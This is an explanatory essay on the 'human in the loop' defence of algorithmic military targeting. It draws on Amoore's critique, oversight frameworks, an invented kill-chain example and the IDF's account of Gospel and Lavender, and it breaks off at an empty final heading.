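# The "human in the loop" as a defence of algorithmic targeting

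## What does "human in the loop" mean in military targeting?

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve a system's proposal before it takes effect. In military targeting, software typically proposes a person or building that it has picked out of a mass of data as a likely target, and an intelligence analyst, a commander or both decide whether to approve it. Public argument about such software grew with reports of its use in Gaza from 2023 and in the American strikes on Iran in 2026. When journalists or lawyers object to it, officials often answer that the software is only a tool and that a human always decides. Critics think this answer settles very little, and the political geographer Louise Amoore goes further, calling the human in the loop "an impossible figure".

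Both sides tend to use the phrase as though everyone knew what the human does. The wording does little to explain this, because it comes from a different kind of work.

### From gun control to weapons policy

In engineering, a feedback loop measures a result, compares it with the desired result, makes a correction and measures again. A thermostat does this, and so did an anti-aircraft gunner of the 1940s, who saw how far his sight lagged behind the aircraft, turned a handle to correct it, and checked the new gap. According to Bissell's *History of automatic control*, classical control theory emerged during and just after the Second World War from work driven by the demand for better gun control systems. Over the following decades, researchers studied the human operator as another component of the loop, and *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) reviewed many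 attempts to describe skilled operators in equations.

A gunner tracking an aircraft is in the loop continuously, because the gun stops following the aircraft if the gunner is removed. In present-day targeting, "in the loop" usually refers to a person giving a yes or no at one point in a long process, so a reader who pictures the gunner will greatly overestimate how much that person does.

The military sense developed around a different loop, the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, used it to describe decisions in combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the Air Force predicted that by 2047 technology would cut the time for that cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds. Humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in" it, monitoring decisions as machines carried them out and keeping the power to override them.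 The Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the plan, but by then the vocabulary had entered public debate.

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted armed robots by how much a person is involved in their actions. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command. The Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan worked this way. The aircraft provided surveillance and identified targets, and a person, often on the other side of the world, decided whether to fire.

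With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts unless a supervising person stops it. The usual example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended warships since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a sailor normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to automatic mode when more missiles arrive than a person can track.

With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Horowitz describes a plausible one, a missile that flies where communications are jammed, turns on its seeker, finds an enemy aircraft by computer vision and destroys it. Nobody can recall the missile after launch.

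These categories describe modes of use better than machines. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Supervision can also be minimal. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotics writer Peter Singer as saying that the operator of the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, had half a second to override it. The organisation therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the human on the loop supervised it too little to matter.

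American policy on conventional weapons does not use these terms. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says that its drafters deliberately left out "human in the loop". On his reading, a commander who authorises a mission has supplied human judgment, and nobody need approve each target. A 2022 policy document does promise a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons. Horowitz would drop the phrase for everything else, because it suggests a continuous supervision that even existing conventional weapons lack. He also wants the Pentagon to field autonomous weapons faster, which gives him a motive to read the directive generously, but its text does refer to judgment rather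 than loops. Officials who tell the public that American policy requires a human in the loop for every strike are therefore wrong.

### From data to strike

Armies write their own targeting procedures and keep much of the detail secret, so an invented case is easier to follow. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, traces one attack from the first data to the aftermath. (A "kill chain" is the series of steps between noticing a target and hitting it.) Both groups are critics of the technology, and they set the story on a bad day, with an emergency and no translator on duty. They say that advanced militaries already use every kind of software in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

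An army at war starts by collecting satellite images, phone records, camera footage and social media posts from a town across the border, far more than analysts could read. Algorithms scan the satellite images for changes, and in a month they flag twelve sites of unusual activity. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Software now logs every phone that enters the site. One phone triggers an alert when it arrives, then sends a text message, which the system intercepts and translates. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect and has to trust the translation. It contains the words "launching soon", which set off an emergency procedure.

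The next step is target identification, in which someone judges whether a person or object is a lawful military target. The software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The army also has a scoring system that rates every resident from 1 to 10 for likely membership of the opposing force, and classes anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven. A human analyst must look at the evidence and confirm or reject the rating, but because of the emergency the analyst has only three minutes. The file contains some machine-translated posts and shows that Christo made six calls to members of the opposing force in two weeks and three trips near a base. It also lists about 20 per cent of his Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook connections as members. The analyst skips part of the file and confirms the rating.

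The system then generates an intelligence report, and the command quickly approves sending a surveillance drone. The drone's software labels the objects four people are loading onto trucks as large boxes or crates. It labels the people as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

A recommendation should then go through a legal and collateral assessment, in which people ask whether the target is a military one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military gain. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) cites two Israeli academics who say that in their country's forces, an intelligence officer's assessment goes to a "target room", where legal officers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers accept or reject it. But these reviewers work from the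 file that reaches them. If it lists Christo as a fighter, the lawyers will weigh the harm to civilians around him without counting him as a civilian.

The commander then approves the strike, and officials usually mean this approval when they say that a human decides. A pilot or operator carries out the strike. Afterwards, analysts study images of the site to judge what the weapon hit, whom it killed, and whether to strike again.

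Before anyone recommended a strike on the convoy, the software had produced an anomaly flag, an alert, a translation, an identity match, a score, a report and a set of image labels, but only the score came with a stated duty to review it.

### How a model turns data into a score

To build a scoring system, developers start with records of people whose status they take as known, each labelled "member" or "not a member". These labelled records are the "ground truth", the data the model treats as correct when it learns, even though the labels may be wrong. A training program then searches the records for patterns in calls, contacts and movements that separate the two groups.

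Airwars mentions decision trees as a common method. A decision tree reaches a verdict through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone calls known members more than five times a week and whether they have been near a base. A "random forest" combines hundreds of such trees, each built from a different random part of the data. The score is the share of trees that classify the person as a member, so 350 trees out of 500 gives 0.7, or seven on a ten-point scale.

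So the score measures how closely Christo's record resembles the records that somebody labelled "member". It means he has a 70 per cent chance of being a fighter only if someone has checked that about seven in ten people with his score are fighters. A brother, a doctor or a shopkeeper near the base may leave much the same trail of calls and visits as a fighter.

Errors in the ground truth, the labels used to train and test a model, are hard to catch later because a model that reproduces them perfectly will appear highly accurate when tested against the same labels. Sharma relays press reports that the people who trained Lavender, an Israeli system for marking suspected militants, used the label "Hamas" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants.

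The threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. People set it and can change it, and a small change can have a large effect. In an invented example, a town has 10,000 adults, 200 of whom belong to the opposing army. With the threshold at seven, the model flags 160 of the 200 members and mistakenly flags 98 of the other 9,800 adults, or 1 per cent. The list has 258 names, and 38 per cent of them are wrong. If somebody lowers the threshold to six, the same model flags 180 members and 294 other adults, or 3 per cent. The list then has 474 names, and 62 per cent of them are wrong.

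The threshold also sets the workload. At three minutes a name, 258 names take one analyst about 13 hours, and 474 take nearly 24. Lowering the threshold therefore requires more analysts, more hours or less time per name, while the rule that a human approves every target stays the same.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in Christo's story is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or recommends information for a person who formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s. Early ones followed rules that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. One of the paper's examples, Palantir's MetaConstellation, combines satellite, radar and social media feeds and runs object detection and text analysis on them. According to the company, it also notifies users when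 conditions they have defined occur.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers both "on" and "out of" the loop, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted of the earlier version. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

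Wood and colleagues insist on keeping the two classes apart because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to the other. They have a point, since the obvious worry about a missile that picks its own target is that nobody can stop it, while the worry about a ranking program, which doesn't fire anything, is how it affects the judgment of the people who read its output.

The same distinction determines which rules apply. The American directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", so on its face a program that only recommends targets is exempt from its testing requirements and senior reviews. The U.S. Department of Defense's earlier version of the directive allowed human-supervised weapons to defend bases and ships, but "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A program that recommends people as targets does not come under the directive, provided that a person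 does the firing. Other law still binds the people who use it.

The classification also matters politically. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous killing. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. A government that can truthfully call its targeting software "decision support" distances it from the least popular use.

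### What a signature covers

A person's approval separates a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon, but approvals differ enormously. One analyst may study a building for weeks, with a translator and several independent sources, before signing. Christo's analyst had three minutes. The operator of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, receives a recommendation a split second after the radar detects a rocket and has to decide at once whether to fire. All three are in the loop, but a hurried reviewer is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Approvals also differ in how much they cover. Horowitz imagines a commander who sends out uncrewed aircraft with authority to attack enemy bombers, so that one decision covers every missile they launch.

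Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a cleaner distinction, based on what happens without the human rather than on where the human stands. Involvement is *constitutive* if the process can produce no effective output unless the person contributes. It is *corrective* if the process runs by default and the person can prevent or change the result. They locate the break between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this as one more step up, but if the operator has fainted, nothing happens at level five, while at level six the machine goes ahead.

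On this account, a compulsory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become. "A human approves every target" can therefore be true of an office where nobody has rejected a name in months. It means only that a person's approval is required, while critics of algorithmic targeting care about whether that person catches mistakes. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" without judgment does not qualify, and a well-prepared supervisor *on* the loop may protect people better than someone *in* the loop whose approval is perfunctory.

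Jungherr and colleagues make a similar demand, which they call meaningful human control: the person must understand the system, be able to step in, and answer for the result. Horowitz reports that the United States has consistently opposed that phrase because many existing guided weapons would not meet the standard. Defenders of human approval can also fairly say that even a minimal check has some worth, because no strike goes ahead unless somebody acts, and one refusal is enough to stop it.

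A person's role depends on the decision in question. The analyst was a gate for classifying Christo as a target, but no one was a gate for his score, because the system rated every resident automatically. Whoever set the threshold at seven, and can revise it, has what Baum and Laux call an anticipatory role, shaping every later case without signing off on any of them.

They also test for independence, meaning whether the person could have formed the same judgment without the system. A judge who receives a software estimate of reoffending risk can still hear the case and apply the law, and may sentence against the estimate. Christo's analyst knew him through an automatic phone match, machine-translated posts and a contact list the software had compiled, and had no other source to check the seven against.

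## Why does Louise Amoore call the human in the loop an impossible figure?

Louise Amoore, a professor at Durham University, has spent years studying how states use data at their borders. Her objection to the human in the loop concerns the point at which that person enters the process, so it would apply even to a patient, sceptical reviewer with plenty of time. Most critics of algorithmic targeting object instead that the reviewer is too rushed or too trusting. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, the manuscript of an article published in 2019 as "Doubt and the Algorithm", Amoore calls the human in the loop "an impossible figure who can never meaningfully engage the plurality of posthuman doubts" inside the calculation. In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore (2020) built a general account of algorithms and responsibility on similar ideas.

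"Posthuman" is her word for mixtures of people and machines in which no single person is in charge. Her prose draws on French philosophy and feminist studies of science and can be hard to pin down, but the argument behind the phrase is short enough to set out in steps:

1. A trained model holds a great many weighted possibilities, and other weightings would have given other results for the same person.
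2. The model must condense all of them into one output, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Officials bring in the human as the guarantor of ethics only when that number appears.
4. A person who meets only the number cannot engage the doubts and alternatives that disappeared on the way to it.
5. So the human in the loop cannot do the job that officials give them.

### From many weights to one number

Amoore mostly has neural networks in mind. A neural network passes signals through layers of simple units, multiplying each signal by a number called a weight as it passes from one unit to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the ground-truth labels. Large networks of the kind she discusses have hundreds of millions of weights.

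Amoore describes the contents of such a model as doubts in the form of "weighted probabilities". Taken literally this is wrong, since a weight isn't a probability and a network doesn't doubt anything. Her point is that the final score leaves out two facts. Many different settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well, and some of them would give a particular person a quite different score. Somebody also chose the labels, the data and the threshold, and could have chosen differently.

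Her second step is stated too strongly. She writes that the structure of these algorithms dictates a single value between 0 and 1, but many networks output a separate number for each kind of object they can recognise, and designers can make a model report a range, so a single score is a design choice. She could more safely claim that somebody or something must reduce many considerations to a yes or a no, because a strike either happens or does not. Human judgment does this too. Amoore is troubled that most of this reduction is over before the supposedly responsible person gets involved.

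Amoore cites two 2015 studies of surveillance, one by the British parliament's intelligence committee and one by the US National Academy of Sciences, as evidence that officials bring the human in at the end. She also points to police use of facial recognition in city streets. The software picks a face out of the crowd, an officer decides whether to stop the person, and the police describe the officer's decision as the meaningful one. But the officer cannot see the weights and thresholds that led the software to pick that face. Christo's analyst was in the same position when he received the score of seven.

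### What a score of 0.67 leaves out

In a public conversation with the legal scholar Fleur Johns, published by the UNSW Centre for Ideas as *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore asked the audience to imagine police watching a crowd gather for a protest in London or Sydney. A facial recognition system might output something like "point six, seven" for one of the protesters. By then, she said, there must have been a debate about the threshold for a person of interest, and the data might include people's social media feeds as well as their faces.

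She doesn't discuss the number further, but an invented example of two protesters, Ana and Ben, shows what can produce it. Suppose a very simple model adds up points for and against each person being someone the police want. It then converts the total, *t*, to a number between 0 and 1 with a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | −2.0 | −2.0 |
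| Face resembles a photograph on the watchlist | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| Posts about the protest | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Attendance at earlier protests | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ana looks very like a wanted woman and has no other connection with the protest movement. If the system is wrong about her, she is only a lookalike, and an officer could find that out by asking for her identity card. Ben hardly resembles anybody on the watchlist, but he scores 0.67 because he goes to protests and writes about them. Checking his identity card would not help, because the doubt in his case is whether going to protests should count against a person. A threshold of 0.65 flags them both, and one of 0.70 flags neither.

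Showing the officer the table works when there are only three ingredients, so the limited information in a single number does not by itself prove that review is impossible. Amoore answers that real systems cannot be broken down so neatly. In a 2018 interview (Woznicki, *The politics of artificial intelligence*), she said that a minute change to the weights in one layer can shift the output dramatically, and that an image-recognition network can have millions of parameters, far more than a person could meaningfully understand. She is therefore sceptical of calls to "open the black box".

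Companies sell explanations along with scores. Amoore watched Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence firm, pitch its "threat centaur" to government departments. The system would judge that an event was critical and then give a human-readable reason, so that someone could authorise action. Such a reason is useful if it is faithful to the calculation. But like the score, it is a condensed output, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell what it left out.

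### Tuning a border

Of all Amoore's work, her fieldwork with people who build these systems bears most directly on official claims about human control. She interviewed designers of deep learning algorithms (neural networks with many layers) for border and immigration control. One computer scientist told her that he "plays with" his networks. He had trained a model on records of past travel and immigration, and would take it to the uniformed border team in the next building to test it against the outputs they had specified. The designers adjusted weights in one of the inner layers and watched the risk scores move towards the target or away from it. In the interview with Woznicki, Amoore called the gap between the scores and the target a "space of play".

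So the designers worked backwards from a result that somebody wanted. Amoore (2022), in *Machine learning political orders*, worries that this approach leaves out political questions. If a government sets an immigration cap as the target, designers can adjust everything else until the model meets it, and the process includes no step for asking whether there should be a cap.

Thresholds are just as adjustable. Amoore quotes a handbook by two computer scientists, Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, who tell readers to experiment with a detection system's sensitivity, balancing the aim of finding everything unusual against the rate of alarms their team can handle. Amoore says she very often heard analysts and police operators remark that they could just move the threshold if the output wasn't useful. This makes it harder to see the reviewer as an independent check, because the number of reviewers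 and the time they have help to determine which people the system flags.

In Amoore's account, the decision that a particular traveller is a risk cannot be traced to one person. She writes that the answers to questions about sensitivity and error are "never authored by a clearly identifiable human". They come from a mixture of designers, frontline officers, mathematical techniques, training data and the learning process. Jeffery's (2021) review of the book, *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, adds that various engineers keep updating such systems, which also incorporate other algorithms with their own creators and data.

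Amoore's own observations count against the strongest reading of this claim. A designer changed the weights, the border team specified the target, and an analyst moved the threshold. An organisation that kept decent records could name all of them, but it could not name an author of the whole, meaning someone who intended this traveller to get this score. Even this weaker claim casts doubt on a habit that Amoore describes in *On Intuition*, that of seeking one identifiable person to call to account in legal cases, such as a surgeon who made an error or a drone pilot who wrongly targeted someone. This person is often called the human in the loop.

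Coyne (2021), in *Ethics and feature detection*, thinks Amoore spreads authorship too widely. If officials close a school because the average age in a district is 45, he argues, the blame belongs to the people who did the analysis and the people who acted on it, not to the residents whose ages went into the average. He is right about the residents, since supplying a data point, usually without knowing it, doesn't make someone an author of the model. But his objection doesn't apply to the designers and officers in Amoore's border laboratory, whom he would also hold responsible. Her fieldwork cannot settle the further question of whether sharing authorship in this way relieves a commander of responsibility.

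Amoore describes revealing scenes from her fieldwork but doesn't count how often such things happen. The scenes come from borders, policing and hospitals, where nobody has to approve an airstrike in three minutes. They show that people can and do tune such systems towards a result they want. Finding out how often armies do the same would require other evidence.

### Which human?

When Johns asked what was wrong with keeping a human in the loop, Amoore said she completely understood the wish to make a human the locus of responsibility, but gave two reasons for thinking that it narrows the discussion.

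One reason is that "the human" has never meant everybody. Amoore borrowed this point from the feminist scholar Donna Haraway, who argued decades earlier that talk of human agency tends to concern a tiny fraction of humanity, chiefly white men with the power to control outcomes. In targeting, the phrase refers to the officer who gives approval. It leaves out the workers who label training data, some of them through online marketplaces that pay by the task, and the people whom the system scores. This is a fair complaint about how reassuring the word sounds, but it has no bearing on whether the officer is good at catching mistakes, since a more representative panel of officers could miss just as many.

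Her other, more fundamental reason is that past human decisions are already part of the model. She gave the example of a British police force that uses an algorithm to help decide whether to keep an arrested person in custody. The model was trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier decisions and their outcomes, so an officer who follows its advice is relying on the judgments of many predecessors, including careless and prejudiced ones, and cannot ask any of them why they decided as they did. Similarly, one visa applicant's approval helps set the boundary that later excludes another applicant. It is therefore misleading to picture a machine making a recommendation and a human only then exercising judgment, because human judgments already shaped the recommendation. Amoore notes that even wrongful detentions are used to tune the next model.

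Amoore interviewed surgeons who were learning new forms of cancer surgery with robots, and noticed that they kept saying "we". When she asked whether they meant the surgical team, they said they meant the robot as well. Its wrist could turn in ways that a human wrist cannot, which let them operate on parts of a patient they couldn't reach before. One experienced surgeon said the robot had changed her sense of where her own agency ended. Amoore believes that something similar happens to radiologists who work with image-recognition software and to border guards who work with risk scores.

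A check is most useful when it is independent of what it checks. If a year of reading scores has taught an analyst to notice only what the scores measure, agreement between analyst and software is poor evidence that either is right. The analyst would also have lost the independence that Baum and Laux look for.

The surgeons' "we" is weak evidence, however. Violinists talk about their instruments in the same way. A surgeon's hands guide the robot continuously, which makes her much more like the anti-aircraft gunner of the 1940s than like an analyst who approves a file. And someone who feels at one with a tool may still notice at once when it slips. Experiments can measure whether people who work with a recommendation system lose the ability to disagree with it, and interviews about how the work feels are a poor substitute.

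### Trusting what nobody can see inside

"Impossible figure" combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The claim about knowledge is that a reviewer cannot engage with what the model discarded. The claim about authorship is that no identifiable person produced the result. The ethical claim is that treating the output as a settled answer does harm, even if the output is correct. For example, a model written by a lone programmer could have an identifiable author even though nobody understands it, and a committee could produce a scoring sheet that everyone understands but no one person wrote.

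The claim about knowledge faces a serious objection. People routinely and responsibly use things whose inner workings they cannot see, and nobody calls them impossible figures for doing so. A doctor prescribes based on a blood test without being able to follow the chemistry, a pilot in cloud trusts the altimeter, and an intelligence officer relies on an informant whose thoughts she cannot know.

Amoore makes her objection harder to sustain by insisting that people are opaque too. Following the philosopher Judith Butler, she holds that nobody can give a complete account of their own actions, and she says that algorithms did not create this problem. Opacity therefore cannot be what disqualifies a person from reviewing an algorithm's score, because it would equally disqualify every commander who reads a human analyst's report.

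The best reply on her behalf is that people rely on opaque things responsibly only under certain conditions. Laboratories have compared the blood test with thousands of cases where the answer is known. The test works the same way this week as last week, the manufacturer lists when it fails, and the doctor can also examine the patient. The intelligence officer can ask her informant how he knows, and press him when his story changes. A reviewer who receives only a score may have none of these safeguards. Somebody may have retuned the model since its last test or moved the threshold yesterday. Checking the model against known cases is also unusually hard in war, because often no one establishes afterwards whether the dead man was a fighter. If the army simply records him as one, a mistaken identification is counted as correct.

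Amoore's main historical example, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, shows how much these conditions matter. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas could leak past the rubber seals of the booster rockets, and the previous evening engineers at Thiokol, which made the rockets, had warned NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. It was 28 degrees at launch. NASA managers had excluded the evidence on temperature because they judged it incomplete, and they were reassured by 24 earlier flights without the loss of a mission.

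NASA told the commission of inquiry that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, remarked that at that rate a shuttle could fly every day for 300 years between accidents. He gathered people who had worked on the components and asked each of them to write down a probability of failure on a slip of paper. They all wrote much higher probabilities than NASA's, with the seal engineers putting it at 1 in 25 and those who knew the orbiter's engines at 1 in 200.

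The clean record was poor evidence that the flights were safe. If the true risk was 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.96 to the power of 24, or about 38 per cent. The record was therefore compatible with a risk 4,000 times greater than the official one. An army that trusts a scoring system because the first couple of dozen strikes seemed to go well is relying on equally poor evidence.

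Amoore writes that Feynman's purpose was not to correct an inaccuracy but to dramatise how incalculable the risk was. This is hard to accept, because the slips of paper had numbers on them, and those numbers were much better than NASA's. On the official figure, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000. Feynman also found the missing doubts without any special view into NASA's computer model, by asking the people who knew the parts. A launch official could have done the same on 27 January, and the Thiokol engineers had raised their doubts without being asked.

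So a person at the end of the process can sometimes recover the doubts that an organisation has discarded, and "never" is too strong. But someone who receives a score still cannot responsibly vouch for it if they have nobody to question about it and no test results for cases of that kind. A great many humans in the loop may well be in this position because of how their employers have arranged the work, which employers can change.

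Amoore would probably dislike this defence of her argument, since it turns a philosophical impossibility into a problem of staffing and testing. Feynman's engineers had handled the seals and could estimate the probability that a physical part would fail. Her one good reply is to ask whether computer scientists could be expected to do the same for *their* piece of a machine learning system, when the system learns from its errors and one algorithm acts on the output of another. They surely could not for a single weight in a network, but they often could for a translation program or a tool that matches phones to names.

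### When the score is right

Better testing would not satisfy Amoore, because her ethical claim does not depend on error. On 25 April 2019 Amara Majeed, a Muslim American activist, found that the Sri Lankan authorities had published her photograph among those of people wanted for the Easter Sunday bombings. The police admitted the mistake later that day, but she had already received racist abuse and death threats. According to Amoore's *The deep border* (2021), a facial recognition algorithm had given Majeed a similarity score above a threshold the state had set.

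Amoore thinks the correction did not address the real problem, though most people would see this as a case for a careful human reviewer, who would have compared the faces and stopped the release. States still break people up, including those they have identified correctly, into attributes such as their writing, their politics and their parents' journeys, and judge them by how close those attributes are to other people's.

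Amoore describes two kinds of foreclosure. An algorithm condenses many potential outcomes into one that appears to resolve a political difficulty. It also closes off claims that people have not yet made, by fixing in advance the attributes through which a state will recognise them. In her conversation with Johns, she illustrated this with the British school examinations of 2020. The pandemic had cancelled the exams, so the authorities awarded grades using a formula tied to each school's past results. The formula was an old-fashioned rule rather than machine learning. Amoore was struck that the teenagers who protested in the street wanted it scrapped rather than made fairer. She took them to be objecting to the idea of calculating their futures from the records of others.

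This is also why she dislikes the label "decision support". She thinks a score makes a difficult political judgment look as if a calculation has resolved it, whereas the label suggests that the score only contributes modestly to somebody else's decision. Speaking to Woznicki, she asked what people value in a human decision, given that judges and border guards also make mistakes. She answered that a person who decides while admitting that they are in the dark leaves other paths open.

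Human deciders often don't admit doubt. A commander using no software can be certain and wrong, while a program could print its error rate on every page. Amoore values an attitude to uncertainty that neither people nor machines reliably supply. Her ethics also offers little help with timing, because she gives no rule for how much doubt should stop a strike. Someone defending a town under rocket fire has to act at some point, and waiting another hour because of doubt is also a decision that harms people.

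Ben's case, however, shows that her argument has some merit. Even if the model is well tested and 67 per cent of people with his score are on the police's list of wanted activists, that doesn't settle whether going to protests is a decent reason to stop a man in the street. Similarly, in targeting, however accurately a pattern of phone calls predicts membership of an armed group, that accuracy can't settle whether membership of that sort makes someone a lawful target.

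### Partial accounts in place of a guarantor

Amoore says she does not want to put the human back in the loop. She asks for partial accounts rather than full transparency, which she thinks neither people nor algorithms can provide. A partial account is an incomplete but honest statement of where a system came from and where it fails. In one of her imagined examples, a face-matching system cannot read a face in 14 per cent of cases because of the lighting. She calls for "doubtfulness", a habit of recalling such limits when the output makes them easy to forget.

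Amoore also wants to treat the weights as ethically important in themselves. As Jeffery explains, changing the weights in a counter-terrorism system changes how many innocent people it flags, which could mean more civilian deaths. Scientists have warned against making the weights political because even their creators don't know exactly how they work. Amoore sees this as a reason to make them political, since people are already adjusting weights they don't fully understand, and those who suffer the results have an interest in how this is done.

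A partial account of Christo's case might begin with Feynman's slips of paper. If the translation of the intercepted message, the match between phone and man, and the score of seven each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were right would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. In the story, each result is treated as a fact in the next step, and the analyst never sees the 73 per cent figure. Amoore would also ask why calls to members of an armed group should count as evidence of membership at all, and what other interpretations of the same calls the designers had set aside. These seem like good questions for a targeting office, but it is not clear that asking them requires her theory, and a human in the loop could ask them.

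Amoore thinks smaller repairs are necessary but not enough. The British legal group Foxglove showed that an algorithm for sorting visa applications used nationality in a way that broke equality law, and had some of the data removed. Amoore welcomed this but pointed out that a model can discriminate in much the same way using other data. *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'*, a review of her book in Theory, Culture & Society, quotes her view that algorithms "categorically require bias and assumption", because a model that weighted every signal equally could not tell anything apart. She is using "bias" partly in an engineer's sense, to mean unequal weighting, and shifting between that and prejudice makes her conclusion look more inevitable than it is. A model can treat some signals as more important than others without discriminating against Nigerians, for example.

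Reviewers have mostly admired the book but wondered how to apply it. In Society and Space, Erin McElroy asks how anyone would map all of an algorithm's scattered authors and, in practice, reduce the harm they do. McElroy contrasts the theory with the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who organised and stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition. Jeffery considers the lack of policy recommendations one of the book's greatest merits. Amoore told Johns that she deliberately did not map out a political project, which leaves a government with little to implement.

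In *Cloud Ethics*, a forum introduced by Dwyer and O'Grady, geographers were more critical of Amoore. Till Straube found her idea of algorithms as embodied too vague, and noted how often she writes about them as if they reasoned like people. Pip Thornton wanted more about the technology companies that own the systems and profit from them. Amoore replied that blaming a company can provide cover, and that when a firm stops selling one product to the police, people should ask which other uses of the same technique will grow in its place. She made a similar point about the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video. She thought their protest was necessary but separated war from commerce too neatly, since Google and the US Department of Defense also paid for research on teaching robots to recognise and grasp everyday objects.

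Emily Gilbert's question in the same forum matters most for the military case. She asked whether focusing so much on the opacity of algorithms distracts from holding anyone to account for their effects. Amoore took the point seriously and answered that partial accounts give people more places to demand answers. That does not address Gilbert's second worry, which is that armies already know these systems are partial and unruly and have not been put off. If anything, she wrote, they invest because of the promise of finding more than a human could program.

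## How does the Israeli military argue that its systems are only tools for analysts?

In April 2024, the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used its Lavender program to mark 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The IDF replied that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Two months later, it published a fuller version of this argument, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), which it last updated on 19 October 2026.

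In its strongest form, the argument is that the software gives analysts better information and leaves the decisions to people. Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides its military assets among civilians, so finding them means going through satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents, which is more than anyone can read. Software can gather everything the army already knows about a house, including details an analyst working by hand might never find, such as a report from last week that the weapons have gone and a family has moved in. A trained analyst still decides whether the house is a military target, another officer has to agree, and a commander who took no part in the identification decides whether to strike. On this view the software protects civilians, because a better-informed analyst makes fewer mistakes. In a statement to the Washington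 Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the IDF said that if anything the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

### Gospel and Lavender as the IDF describes them

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, deals with physical objects such as buildings. According to the IDF, it combines separate datasets to identify objects that are more likely to have a military link to an armed group, and suggests that an analyst research them. The army first used it operationally in Gaza in 2021.

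The IDF describes Lavender, which deals with people, as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references several layers of intelligence about operatives of armed groups in Gaza. In the April reply, it said more bluntly that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database".

The IDF openly says that the Gospel makes suggestions, but it says nothing similar about Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as assigning ratings to people. Calling Lavender a database doesn't rule this out, since a bank's customer database may also include credit scores calculated by a model. The important questions are whether Lavender contains such a score and, if so, how high it must be before an analyst opens a person's file.

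The IDF also insists that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack". Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, a report for the news agency UPI, found this hard to follow, reasoning that because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, a database of supposed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets. The IDF's distinction is stronger than he suggests. Its rules allow strikes on members of Hamas's military wing and on people who take a direct part in the fighting. A database of "operatives" could include people who are neither, as well as people whose membership nobody has confirmed. But then a great deal depends on the analyst, who has to work out which people the rules allow the IDF to strike, because the database does not show this.

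### From a suggestion to a strike

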